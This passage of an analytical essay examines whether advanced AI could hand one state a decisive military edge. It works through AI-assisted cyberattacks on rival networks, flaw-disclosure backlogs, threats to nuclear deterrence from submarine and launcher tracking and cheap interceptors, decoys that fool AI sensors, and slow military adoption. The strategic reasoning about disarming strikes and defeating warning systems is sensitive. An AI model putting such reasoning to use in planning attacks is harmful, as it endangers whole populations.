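Twelve successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a state would have less than a 1% chance of taking control of 20 such networks if the attempts were independent. It could reduce this uncertainty by running 300 tests for about $50,000, which would raise the lower limit to 99% if every test succeeded. But those tests would use its own copy of the rival's network, and a single changed setting on the real networks might make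 all 20 attacks fail.

### Who finds the flaws first?

Software owners can use the same models to search for flaws in their own systems. They have advantages over attackers because they have the source code, can search before the software goes into use, and can test the actual network instead of a copy. In a two-week exercise, staff at the AI Security Institute used frontier models to look for mistakes in a staging version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

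*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, lists nine arguments that AI will benefit attackers more and nine that it will benefit defenders more. Which side gains more depends largely on how many flaws the software has and what share of them its owner removes before an attacker can use them.

Suppose a military system runs on 10 million lines of code. It has 3,000 flaws if there are 3 per 10,000 lines, or 300 if there are 3 per 100,000. Suppose also that one flaw in a hundred would let an attacker take control, and that the attacker finds every flaw the owner misses.

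| Flaws per 100,000 lines | Total flaws | Flaws that give control | Chance that one is left if the owner removes 90% | If the owner removes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 3 | 300 | 3 | 27% | 3% |

Writing code with a tenth as many flaws protects its owner about as much as leaving a tenth as many unrepaired. If the owner does both, an attacker who was almost certain to get in has only a remote chance. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* examines the contest between cyber offence and defence. ScienceBlog's summary of the study is fairly hopeful for defenders, because AI could remove many flaws before anyone installs the software. That would do little for the old code already in ships, radars and power stations, which often stays in service for decades.

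To carry out a disarming cyberattack, the attacker must get into every system that matters, while the defender needs only enough of them to survive. This is nearly the reverse of spying or crime, where the attacker needs only one hole and the defender must close them all. In the worst case in the table, the attacker has a 96% chance of getting into one system but only a 42% chance of getting into all of 20 independent ones. At 27% per system, the chance of getting into all 20 is practically zero.

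Real systems aren't independent, which is the attacker's best hope. If all 20 run the same operating system, one flaw may let the attacker into all of them, though a single repair, perhaps made the day before the attack, could fix that flaw everywhere. A defender can reduce the danger by running a few essential systems on different software, or by keeping radios, paper maps and manual controls that work without any software.

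### The danger before the repairs are finished

Finding flaws has become much easier, but repairing them still takes a lot of human work. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, so it knew of nearly 1,300 serious flaws with no known repair. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's public dashboard on 23 May as showing 97 repairs for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities.

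These numbers make the situation look worse than it was. Developers customarily get 90 days to repair a flaw, and Anthropic was still early in that period. It probably also missed some unannounced repairs. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that the company wouldn't release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw, but without them outsiders can't check how dangerous the flaws are.

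Companies can move faster on their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to repair over 2,100 vulnerabilities. But every user then has to install the new version, and until they do, the repair can put them at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI also speeds up this comparison. A web company may install an update within hours, while a navy may have to wait until a ship returns to port and engineers have tested the new version.

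A list of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing, because a foreign spy who copied it would get much of what the best model can find without having the model. The owner's government might want the list too, and would then have to choose between keeping the flaws secret and having them repaired, as it did with the weaknesses in encryption.

Defence could therefore win in the end, but the period before that could still be dangerous, because later improvements in security won't help a state that has already suffered a successful attack. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article predicts that attackers will benefit in the short term and defenders in the long term. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers, since defenders can slow intruders down, but calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

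The expected improvement in defence could encourage an attack. A government that has collected hundreds of usable flaws in a rival's systems knows that they will become less valuable with each month of repairs. If it already expects a war, it has a reason to start one sooner. But it would also know that the rival might have secretly repaired some of the flaws, which weakens this incentive.

More attackers will be able to exploit this period. In earlier experiments at RAND, access to AI tools did not make people significantly better at hacking, and they almost never solved the hard tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026, AI agents had made offensive hacking much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A small state could do serious harm this way, but it would still lack the intelligence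 services and armed forces needed to turn that harm into victory.

### What cyberattacks have decided so far

No publicly known cyberattack has decided a war. Stuxnet probably did the most precise damage, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

Ukraine is the best test, because Russia is one of the most capable cyber powers and has had every reason to use its capabilities there. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand. In 2017, Russia released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine, and it spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, some of it to Russian companies.

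The attack most like a disarming strike came on 24 February 2022. About an hour before the invasion began, Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian armed forces used. Ukraine's forces had other ways to communicate, and replacement terminals from Starlink, another satellite network, began arriving within days. Russia failed to take Kyiv. In December 2023, another attack shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million subscribers. Most had service again within about a week, and the front line hardly moved. Weisiger concludes that cyberattacks have had important effects but have never disabled a whole society in the way people once feared.

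A shortage of experts limited these earlier attacks, so an AI-run campaign wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that states have nearly always used cyber weapons tactically because they couldn't predict the effects with confidence, complicated secrecy rules hindered them, and they couldn't assemble enough skilled people to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of people mattered most, and that AI will greatly expand the strategic potential of cyberattacks mainly by easing it.

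That is a good reason to expect bigger cyberattacks than any in Ukraine. With enough AI agents, Russia might have hit the railways, mobile networks, banks and army supply systems in the same hour as the Viasat satellite network. But the NotPetya and Viasat attacks gave Russia no lasting advantage, because NotPetya spread far beyond its target and the Ukrainians found substitutes for Viasat before the Russian army could exploit the gap. A shortage of hackers had little to do with either failure. A larger, AI-run attack would leave the victim more to replace at once, and its military value would depend on how long the repairs took and how far the attacker's army could advance in that time.

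## Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Nobody has publicly shown that AI can find submarines hiding in the open ocean, and until somebody does, nuclear deterrence will probably survive. AI may well make other nuclear weapons easier to find or shoot down, but to undo deterrence, an attacker would have to destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's weapons within minutes, on the first attempt.

This makes nuclear weapons the hardest test for the idea of a decisive advantage. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities with one surviving submarine has not been decisively beaten. Greater wealth doesn't overcome this deterrent, as America's limited influence over Russia shows.

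Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could remove this limit. An attacker would have to stop the rival from firing as soon as it detected the attack, sink its submarines, hit its mobile launchers, destroy its silos and intercept whatever survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to be willing to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these steps have always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

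### How many weapons would survive?

Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each submarine has only a 60% chance of destroying all 10 (0.95^10). If it has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100 (0.99^100). Its chance of destroying every submarine and launcher is 22%.

| Chance of destroying each target | All 10 submarines | All 100 launchers | All 110 targets |
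|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

To be 99% sure of destroying all 110, the attacker would need a 99.991% chance against each.

These figures assume that each success or failure is independent of the others, which is unlikely. A sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same type, so the chance of destroying them all may be higher than the table shows. But one countermeasure that the attacker hadn't expected could save the whole fleet. The attack would then either succeed or fail almost completely, and the attacker can't find out beforehand which will happen.

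A few surviving weapons could do enormous damage. A submarine that escaped with 16 missiles, each carrying six warheads, would have 96 in all. A missile defence that stopped 90% of those warheads would still let about 10 through. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200.

The next table shows the chance that no warhead lands, assuming each submarine carries 96 warheads, each launcher carries one, and the attacker has the same 95% and 99% chances as before.

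| Surviving force | No missile defence | Defence stops 90% of warheads | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| Launchers | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| Both | 22% | 54% | 72% |

Missile defence helps a great deal against a few stray launchers but very little against a submarine, which can fire so many warheads that some will almost certainly get through. An attacker that can't find submarines therefore gains much less from solving the other problems.

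Smaller nuclear powers have less margin for losses. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has only one on patrol. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* warns that even the American submarine force would be brittle if only one boat were on alert, because losing that boat would mean losing all its missiles at once.

Specialists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, since the other 10% could still devastate the United States. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. If that is right, AI could strengthen a state's threats without making a perfect strike possible. But the state's leaders would still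 have to decide that losing two cities was acceptable.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Modern submarines are extremely quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

AI would most plausibly help find submarines by combining many weak clues, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the sensors found. Winter-Levy considers this plausible but very hard, partly because most underwater drones have limited endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away.

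Stefanick explains why better software can't solve the whole problem. A search system makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. If it makes a million an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000 decisions, it produces 240 false alarms a day. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more submarines. AI can improve this trade-off, but it can get only so much information from a noisy signal.

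Submarines also move, possibly into water that the attacker has already searched. For a random search, the standard formula for the chance of finding a given submarine is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where *T* is the time needed to sweep an area equal to the whole search zone once, and *t* is the total time spent searching. The chance is 63% after one such period, 86% after two and 95% after three. Even then, the chance of having found all 10 submarines is only 60%, and the attacker has to keep following the first ones while it looks for the last.

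Satellites might speed up the search. Pimpale proposes using radar satellites to look for wakes, and lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), wakes are hard to detect. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the satellite scans a large area, its images are about ten times coarser. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves. Lasers might find that submarine, but cloud would block them, and it could dive below their range.

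In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. That would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. Navies design submarines to stay hidden for decades, so even a much smaller acceleration could make them detectable.

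The tenfold figure is a scenario rather than a forecast. Researchers have long been trying to use AI to pick out magnetic traces from background noise and to combine different kinds of signals. AI is also beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical outside a laboratory. But as of February, Pruet and colleagues wrote, "no breakthroughs have been confirmed". A detector that could find submarines across an ocean is still conjecture.

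Such a breakthrough would matter a great deal, but it wouldn't make the oceans transparent. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector 1,000 times as sensitive could detect the submarine from only about 10 times as far away. If that increased the range from 1 kilometre to 10, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 32,000 detectors instead of 3.2 million. A rich state could conceivably build 32,000, but its rivals would probably notice and could sabotage or jam them.

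American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in smaller areas near home, where aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines protect them. Stefanick expects new sensors and drones to help these defenders first, because they are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt Russian and Chinese submarines than it once did. Its Atlantic and Pacific fleets had 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

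Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. This depends on both sides' technology improving roughly in parallel, which would not happen if one state gained a very large lead in AI. The US Navy had a somewhat similar advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

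### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because satellites and aircraft already collect far more images and signals than analysts can study. *AI and ISR* cites the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that new technology is undermining concealment, traditionally a cheaper way to protect weapons than hardening them.

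The attacker has to know where each truck will be when the warhead arrives. Suppose a truck can travel 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres.

| Age of the location when the warhead arrives | Area the truck could be in | Warheads needed per truck |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 28 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 314 km² | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 km² | 100 |

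A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If the attacker knew only where its targets were at launch, destroying 100 trucks carrying nuclear missiles would take 10,000 warheads, far more than any country has ready to fire. The number would be lower because roads limit where trucks can drive, and much lower still if satellites could follow each truck continuously and send corrections to the attacking missiles in flight.

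Ordinary cameras can't provide that coverage. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that darkness and cloud leave the ground visible from space only about 30% of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but the large radar satellites that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007 would have cost about $1 billion each. Watching a given area 75% of the time at one-metre resolution would have required 88 of them.

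Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one. Matching all 88 large satellites might therefore take 8,800 small ones costing $44–88 billion, which is between half the price of the large ones and the same price. Pimpale expects AI to cut this cost tenfold, to about $4–9 billion. This is the strongest part of the cost argument, because the technology already exists and AI would only have to make it cheaper.

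But seeing a truck is easier than knowing what it carries. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry, so even the sharpest satellite pictures couldn't have distinguished it from hundreds of thousands of others. A state could also build decoys. If each of 100 launchers had nine convincing decoys, the attacker would have to hit 1,000 vehicles. The defender could also destroy some satellites in a crisis and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, and none of these defences requires advanced AI.

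### Would interceptors become cheap enough?

Missile defence has always been more expensive than the missiles it has to stop. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would make sense. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them waiting in orbit. Real missiles and interceptors cost far more, but the argument depends only on the ratio between their costs.

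The example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve through automation. Pimpale looks at two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration and sales take another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall only twofold to threefold, to 31–51% of their current level. For a tenfold fall, the companies would also have to cut their remaining costs, which include materials, components and skilled manual work, by about 70–80%.

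Pimpale answers that components contain a lot of intellectual work too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But a factory making tens of thousands of interceptors would spread its design costs over all of them, with or without AI. Most of each interceptor's price would then come from materials and production, where AI saves less unless it also improves the machinery.

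Space technology can become much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran report that an Iridium communications satellite cost about $50 million in the late 1990s, while a Starlink satellite with far more capacity costs about $250,000. This 200-fold drop makes a hundredfold drop in the cost of interceptors less far-fetched. But it took more than 20 years, and rivals could watch it happen.

The defender would still have to pay for launches. At $1,000 per kilogram, putting a 100-kilogram interceptor into orbit costs $100,000, which is Pimpale's entire budget. Most interceptors would also be in the wrong place when a missile takes off, because they keep circling the Earth. If one in 100 is close enough, the defender needs 100 interceptors for each missile the rival can fire at once from the same area. At $100,000 each, that comes to $10 million per missile, the same losing ratio as before.

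Interceptors that hit missiles later in flight avoid this problem but can be fooled by decoys. If a missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, the defender needs at least 10 interceptors, which together cost as much as the missile. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but rivals would hide their best decoys or give misleading signals during missile tests. Hitting missiles before they release anything would be better, but Fetter and Sankaran say nobody has proposed a workable way to do this against launches from deep inside Russia or China.

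The cost argument also assumes that the rival gets no help from AI. A rival with models a year behind the best could make its own missiles and decoys more cheaply too. If both sides' costs fell tenfold, the ratio between them wouldn't change.

Current plans don't suggest the problem is close to being solved. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a desperate state could try to smuggle a bomb into a port.

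### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker could leave the weapons intact and try to prevent anyone from ordering their use. AI would most plausibly help with this through hacking, since models have improved at it so quickly. The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, and some of them probably have flaws that an AI could find.

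Pimpale doubts that AI could disable a rival's warning systems outright, but thinks it could confuse or delay them. A short delay might be enough for an attacker to destroy missiles in their silos before they launch. A submarine-launched missile on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, which leaves little time for a decision even if every system works. Delay is much less useful against submarines at sea, which can wait for days before firing.

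States have prepared for the loss of their command systems. Some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the captain concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Cutting communications might cause such a system to launch the weapons that the attacker wanted to stop.

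New technology is helping the defender protect its communications. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a nuclear power could replace a few large communications satellites with thousands of small ones. With 30,000 in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon anywhere on Earth, and an enemy would struggle to destroy the satellites faster than their owner could launch more.

Nor could an attacker test its methods on the real networks without appearing to start a nuclear war.

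### Does AI help the hunter or the hider?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI may make nuclear forces harder to find. Lin's review of the book (2025) explains two of his reasons. First, more data doesn't help if some of it is false and nobody knows which. Second, as data from more sensors comes in, working out what is happening can become too complex for any computer to finish in time.

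The second reason is weaker than it sounds. As Lin notes, the theory is about the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. A good approximate answer may also take far less computing power than an exact one. But exceptions matter especially in a disarming strike, because a method that works in ordinary cases may miss the one submarine that behaved unusually.

The first reason gets stronger as AI improves. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception, according to *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book. A state could surround each real radio transmitter with hundreds of cheap ones sending realistic AI-generated messages. It could also test its decoys on its own sensors until they worked, while the attacker might first see them on the day of the war.

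Image recognition has failed in this way before. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that did well at finding missiles under familiar conditions. When the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed, it was right only about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A commander who believed the 90% would put the chance of finding all of 10 targets at about 35%, when it was really about one in a million. The test became public in 2021, and today's models are surely much better at recognising missiles, but they could still be overconfident about a decoy that wasn't in their training data.

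Military leaders have also been too optimistic about surveillance. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface, but armies are still able to hide.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy reach a similar conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, their 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They expect AI to help with every part of a disarming strike, but they also expect rivals to respond with countermeasures, many of them simple. However, they told 80,000 Hours that very fast AI progress could change this. If one state's abilities improved faster than another could adapt, there might be periods when the slower state's weapons were vulnerable.

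Some improvements would also be hard for a rival to see. It will notice thousands of new satellites or a sea full of sensors, but it may not notice that an AI has become much better at analysing pictures the other side already had. This seems the most likely way for AI to create a sudden vulnerability. It applies more to missile trucks than to submarines, because useful data on submarines may not exist.

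Even then, a president would have to start a nuclear war based on an AI's assessment that it had found every weapon. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders taking that risk. Pimpale thinks smaller, more accurate warheads could make a first strike more tempting by reducing deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That estimate depends on the attacker knowing exactly where each weapon is. An attacker that had to bombard whole districts to hit moving trucks would kill far more people.

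### What fear alone could do

A state may act on the fear of losing its deterrent long before anyone can take it away, as Russia has already done. CNAS (2022) reports that President Vladimir Putin tied Russia's new types of nuclear weapons to America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and its later missile defences. Those defences never came close to being able to stop Russia's full arsenal.

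The simplest response is to build more weapons. If a state doubles its mobile launchers from 100 to 200, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one has a 13% chance of destroying them all, down from 37%. This can restore the state's confidence, but its rival may see the new launchers as a threat and build more weapons too.

Other responses are cheaper but more dangerous. A government that fears an attack on its leaders or communications may let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons. That makes retaliation more certain but also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. Crews that drive mobile launchers faster to avoid detection are more likely to crash.

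A government might also decide to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. In September 1983, as Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If Soviet leaders had been convinced that they would lose their weapons unless they fired within minutes, he or his superiors might have decided differently.

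As an invented example, suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear launch is 0.1% a year, and such changes raise it to 0.5%. The chance of at least one accidental launch over 20 years would then rise from about 2% to nearly 10%, even if AI never helped find a submarine.

Fear of a sudden breakthrough could also lead a state to strike early. According to Pruet and colleagues, the weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but attacking first becomes more attractive if it expects AI to give its rival a decisive advantage abruptly. The weaker state might begin by destroying radar satellites or interceptors in orbit, which its rival could easily mistake for the start of a nuclear attack.

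Horowitz expects states that trust their nuclear forces to be more careful with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he also stresses the effect of beliefs about technological progress. A government that expects its submarines to become detectable has a reason to automate more of its response, even if that expectation is wrong.

Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, nuclear-armed states have no shared definition of human control and no way to enforce it. A president with five minutes to decide, who sees only what an AI has selected from thousands of sensor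 readings, would still count as a human making the decision.

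## Would better AI make stronger armed forces and states?

Better AI has already made the American armed forces faster, but turning it into lasting military strength takes much longer, because people have to build equipment, learn to use it and change how they fight. American forces used AI heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. Steckler (2026) found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that AI significantly increased the speed and scale of airstrikes but did not bring strategic success. Software spreads faster than hardware, so a state with much better AI should gain first in hacking, intelligence analysis and planning.

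### From a sensor design to a working fleet

Suppose an AI designs a magnetic sensor that detects submarines at ten times the range of today's sensors, but the design requires a superconductor that nobody has made outside a laboratory. The navy that owns the design still needs a prototype, a supply of the superconductor, a factory, a budget, trained crews and new tactics. Its officers must also trust the readings enough to act on them.

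The US Navy's SPY-6 radar took about 20 years to get through these stages. It relies on gallium nitride, a semiconductor that handles more power than the materials in older radars. Researchers made gallium nitride transistors in the 1990s, and in the early 2000s DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a programme to make them good enough for radar. In 2013 the Navy chose a company to develop SPY-6, and the first ship to carry it entered service in 2023.

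The table gives rough guesses for the imagined sensor, with a real case beside each for comparison. The last column assumes that AI does all the intellectual work very well but people still do the building.

| Step | Real case for comparison | Years now | Years with very good AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test a prototype | Predator drone: about 18 months from contract to first use over Bosnia | 2 | 1 |
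| Make the material reliably | Gallium nitride for radar: about 10 years | 8 | 3 |
| Build a factory | TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona: about 4 years | 4 | 3 |
| Get a budget and sign contracts | American defence budgets: about 2 years from first plans to money | 2 | 1 |
| Equip ships and train crews | SPY-6: about 3 years from first delivery to a ship in service | 3 | 2 |
| Change tactics and build trust | The US Army's nuclear reorganisation in the 1950s: nearly 10 years | 5 | 3 |

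The steps take 24 years now if done one after another, and would take 13 with very good AI. If the navy arranges the money while engineers work on the material, and changes its tactics while crews train, the totals fall to 19 and 10. AI then saves nine years, more than half of them on the material, because it can simulate candidates and choose better experiments. It saves less time on pouring concrete, refitting ships or waiting for Congress to vote. An AI that produced only the original design would barely help. If human designers had needed three years for that, the project would take 19 years instead of 22.

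Wars have greatly shortened such projects. American work on the proximity fuze, a radio sensor small enough to fit in an artillery shell, began in 1940. Gunners first shot down an aircraft with it in January 1943, and factories had made about 22 million by 1945. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, expects a total war with a rival such as China to lower most of the barriers to military AI. But he warns that such a war might be over before the United States had adjusted. For example, mass-producing autonomous drones would require replacing Chinese components, and the substitutes don't yet exist.

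The navy could also avoid most of these steps if the breakthrough were a program that found submarines in recordings from its existing sonars. American submarines have received regular sonar upgrades since the late 1990s, so the navy already has a way to deliver new software to them. In April 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video, and had it working in the Middle East by December. Steckler agrees that software-only tools are simpler to build and spread, though they still have to work with old systems and be accepted by their users.

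### Three theories of slow adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy than by inventing it first or dominating the new industry it creates. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, used machine tools in more industries and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States spread computers more widely and stayed ahead. If AI follows this pattern, a country with the second-best models and the most competent users could gain the most. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so that country might not be China.

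Unlike machine tools, AI can teach people to use it, and it can also write the software that connects it to older systems. It could therefore ease the shortage of skilled people on which Ding's theory depends. His cases also concern economic growth over decades, and a state might use a military advantage before its economy had changed much. The atomic bomb gave the United States enormous power without spreading through the economy.

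Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that whether armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they must change to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers with full-length flight decks during the First World War, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at using carriers to win battles. They had treated the carrier as a replacement for the battleship in its main role, while the Royal Navy mostly used it to support battleships.

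Software is cheap to copy, and a small unit can try it without reorganising an army. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* describes how Ukrainian volunteers fielded useful military AI in weeks, while many parts of the Pentagon struggled despite having far more time and money. In *Offset X Evolved* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, expects a force that can improve its tactics and equipment overnight to crush one stuck in a procurement cycle lasting years.

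This is a good answer to the claim that adoption must be slow, but it weakens the case for a lasting advantage. According to Horowitz's theory, innovations that cost little and require little reorganisation spread quickly to everyone. The Ukrainian volunteers' software gave Ukraine an early benefit, but Russia could adopt similar tools without building a new kind of army.

The third theory comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their first use, and the slow changes that organisations make to get the full benefit. Factory owners took roughly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because they had to rearrange their buildings around small electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to take decades too, especially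 where mistakes can kill people. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment.

However, governments can choose to be less careful. According to War on the Rocks, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A state that feared defeat could drop nearly all its safety rules. Hacking doesn't fit the theory well either, because only the attacker needs to adopt the technology.

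Dropping the rules would not make the systems work, though. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) describes a test in which an autonomous weapon's sensors failed to detect marines who approached it inside a cardboard box. Today's models are much better than the ones in that test, but an enemy will keep looking for new ways to fool them.

Plummer, a former Pentagon official, warns that an army can reorganise too early, a danger that all three theories leave out. In the 1950s the US Army scrapped its regiments and formed "Pentomic" divisions, each with five battle groups meant to fight on a nuclear battlefield. The battle groups were too small for long combat, and nuclear weapons turned out to be politically unusable. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the wars it might really fight. In the 2000s the Army began reorganising around Future Combat Systems, a family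 of automated and unmanned vehicles. The technology never matured, and the Army cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars.

Plummer concludes that the Pentagon should use AI where it already works and wait before redesigning the force. That is sensible if AI improves slowly. But if models keep improving at their present pace, an army may not see evidence that it should reorganise until a year or two before a rival finishes reorganising.

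### Could machines build the weapons too?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's answer to the problem of slow production is automation. He imagines robots building more robots and factories until the leading state has millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year.

The argument depends on how fast the factories multiply. A state whose factories make a million drones a year would reach a billion a year in ten years if capacity doubled every year, or in two and a half years if it doubled every three months. The first generation of robots has to come from ordinary factories, and each generation needs metals, motors, chips and electricity. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* points to electricity as a limit even for data centres, because connecting a large one to the grid takes time.

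If this kind of growth is possible, the state with the best models might not achieve it first. American drone makers still depend on Chinese components, so China might be able to start multiplying its factories sooner, even with somewhat worse AI.

### What superb planning can and can't do

In an essay published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger accepts for the sake of argument that AGI would make better and faster military decisions, but he doubts that this would bring easy victories over a capable enemy.

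Weisiger argues that even a perfect planner will often lose, because an intelligent opponent avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever it is. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was also a gamble, since the Allies could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might find the best gamble available, but its plan could still fail.

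Prepared defences make attacking harder. Troops who concentrate for an attack draw heavy fire, while defenders can spread out, hide and give up ground. An AI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects heavy losses even then.

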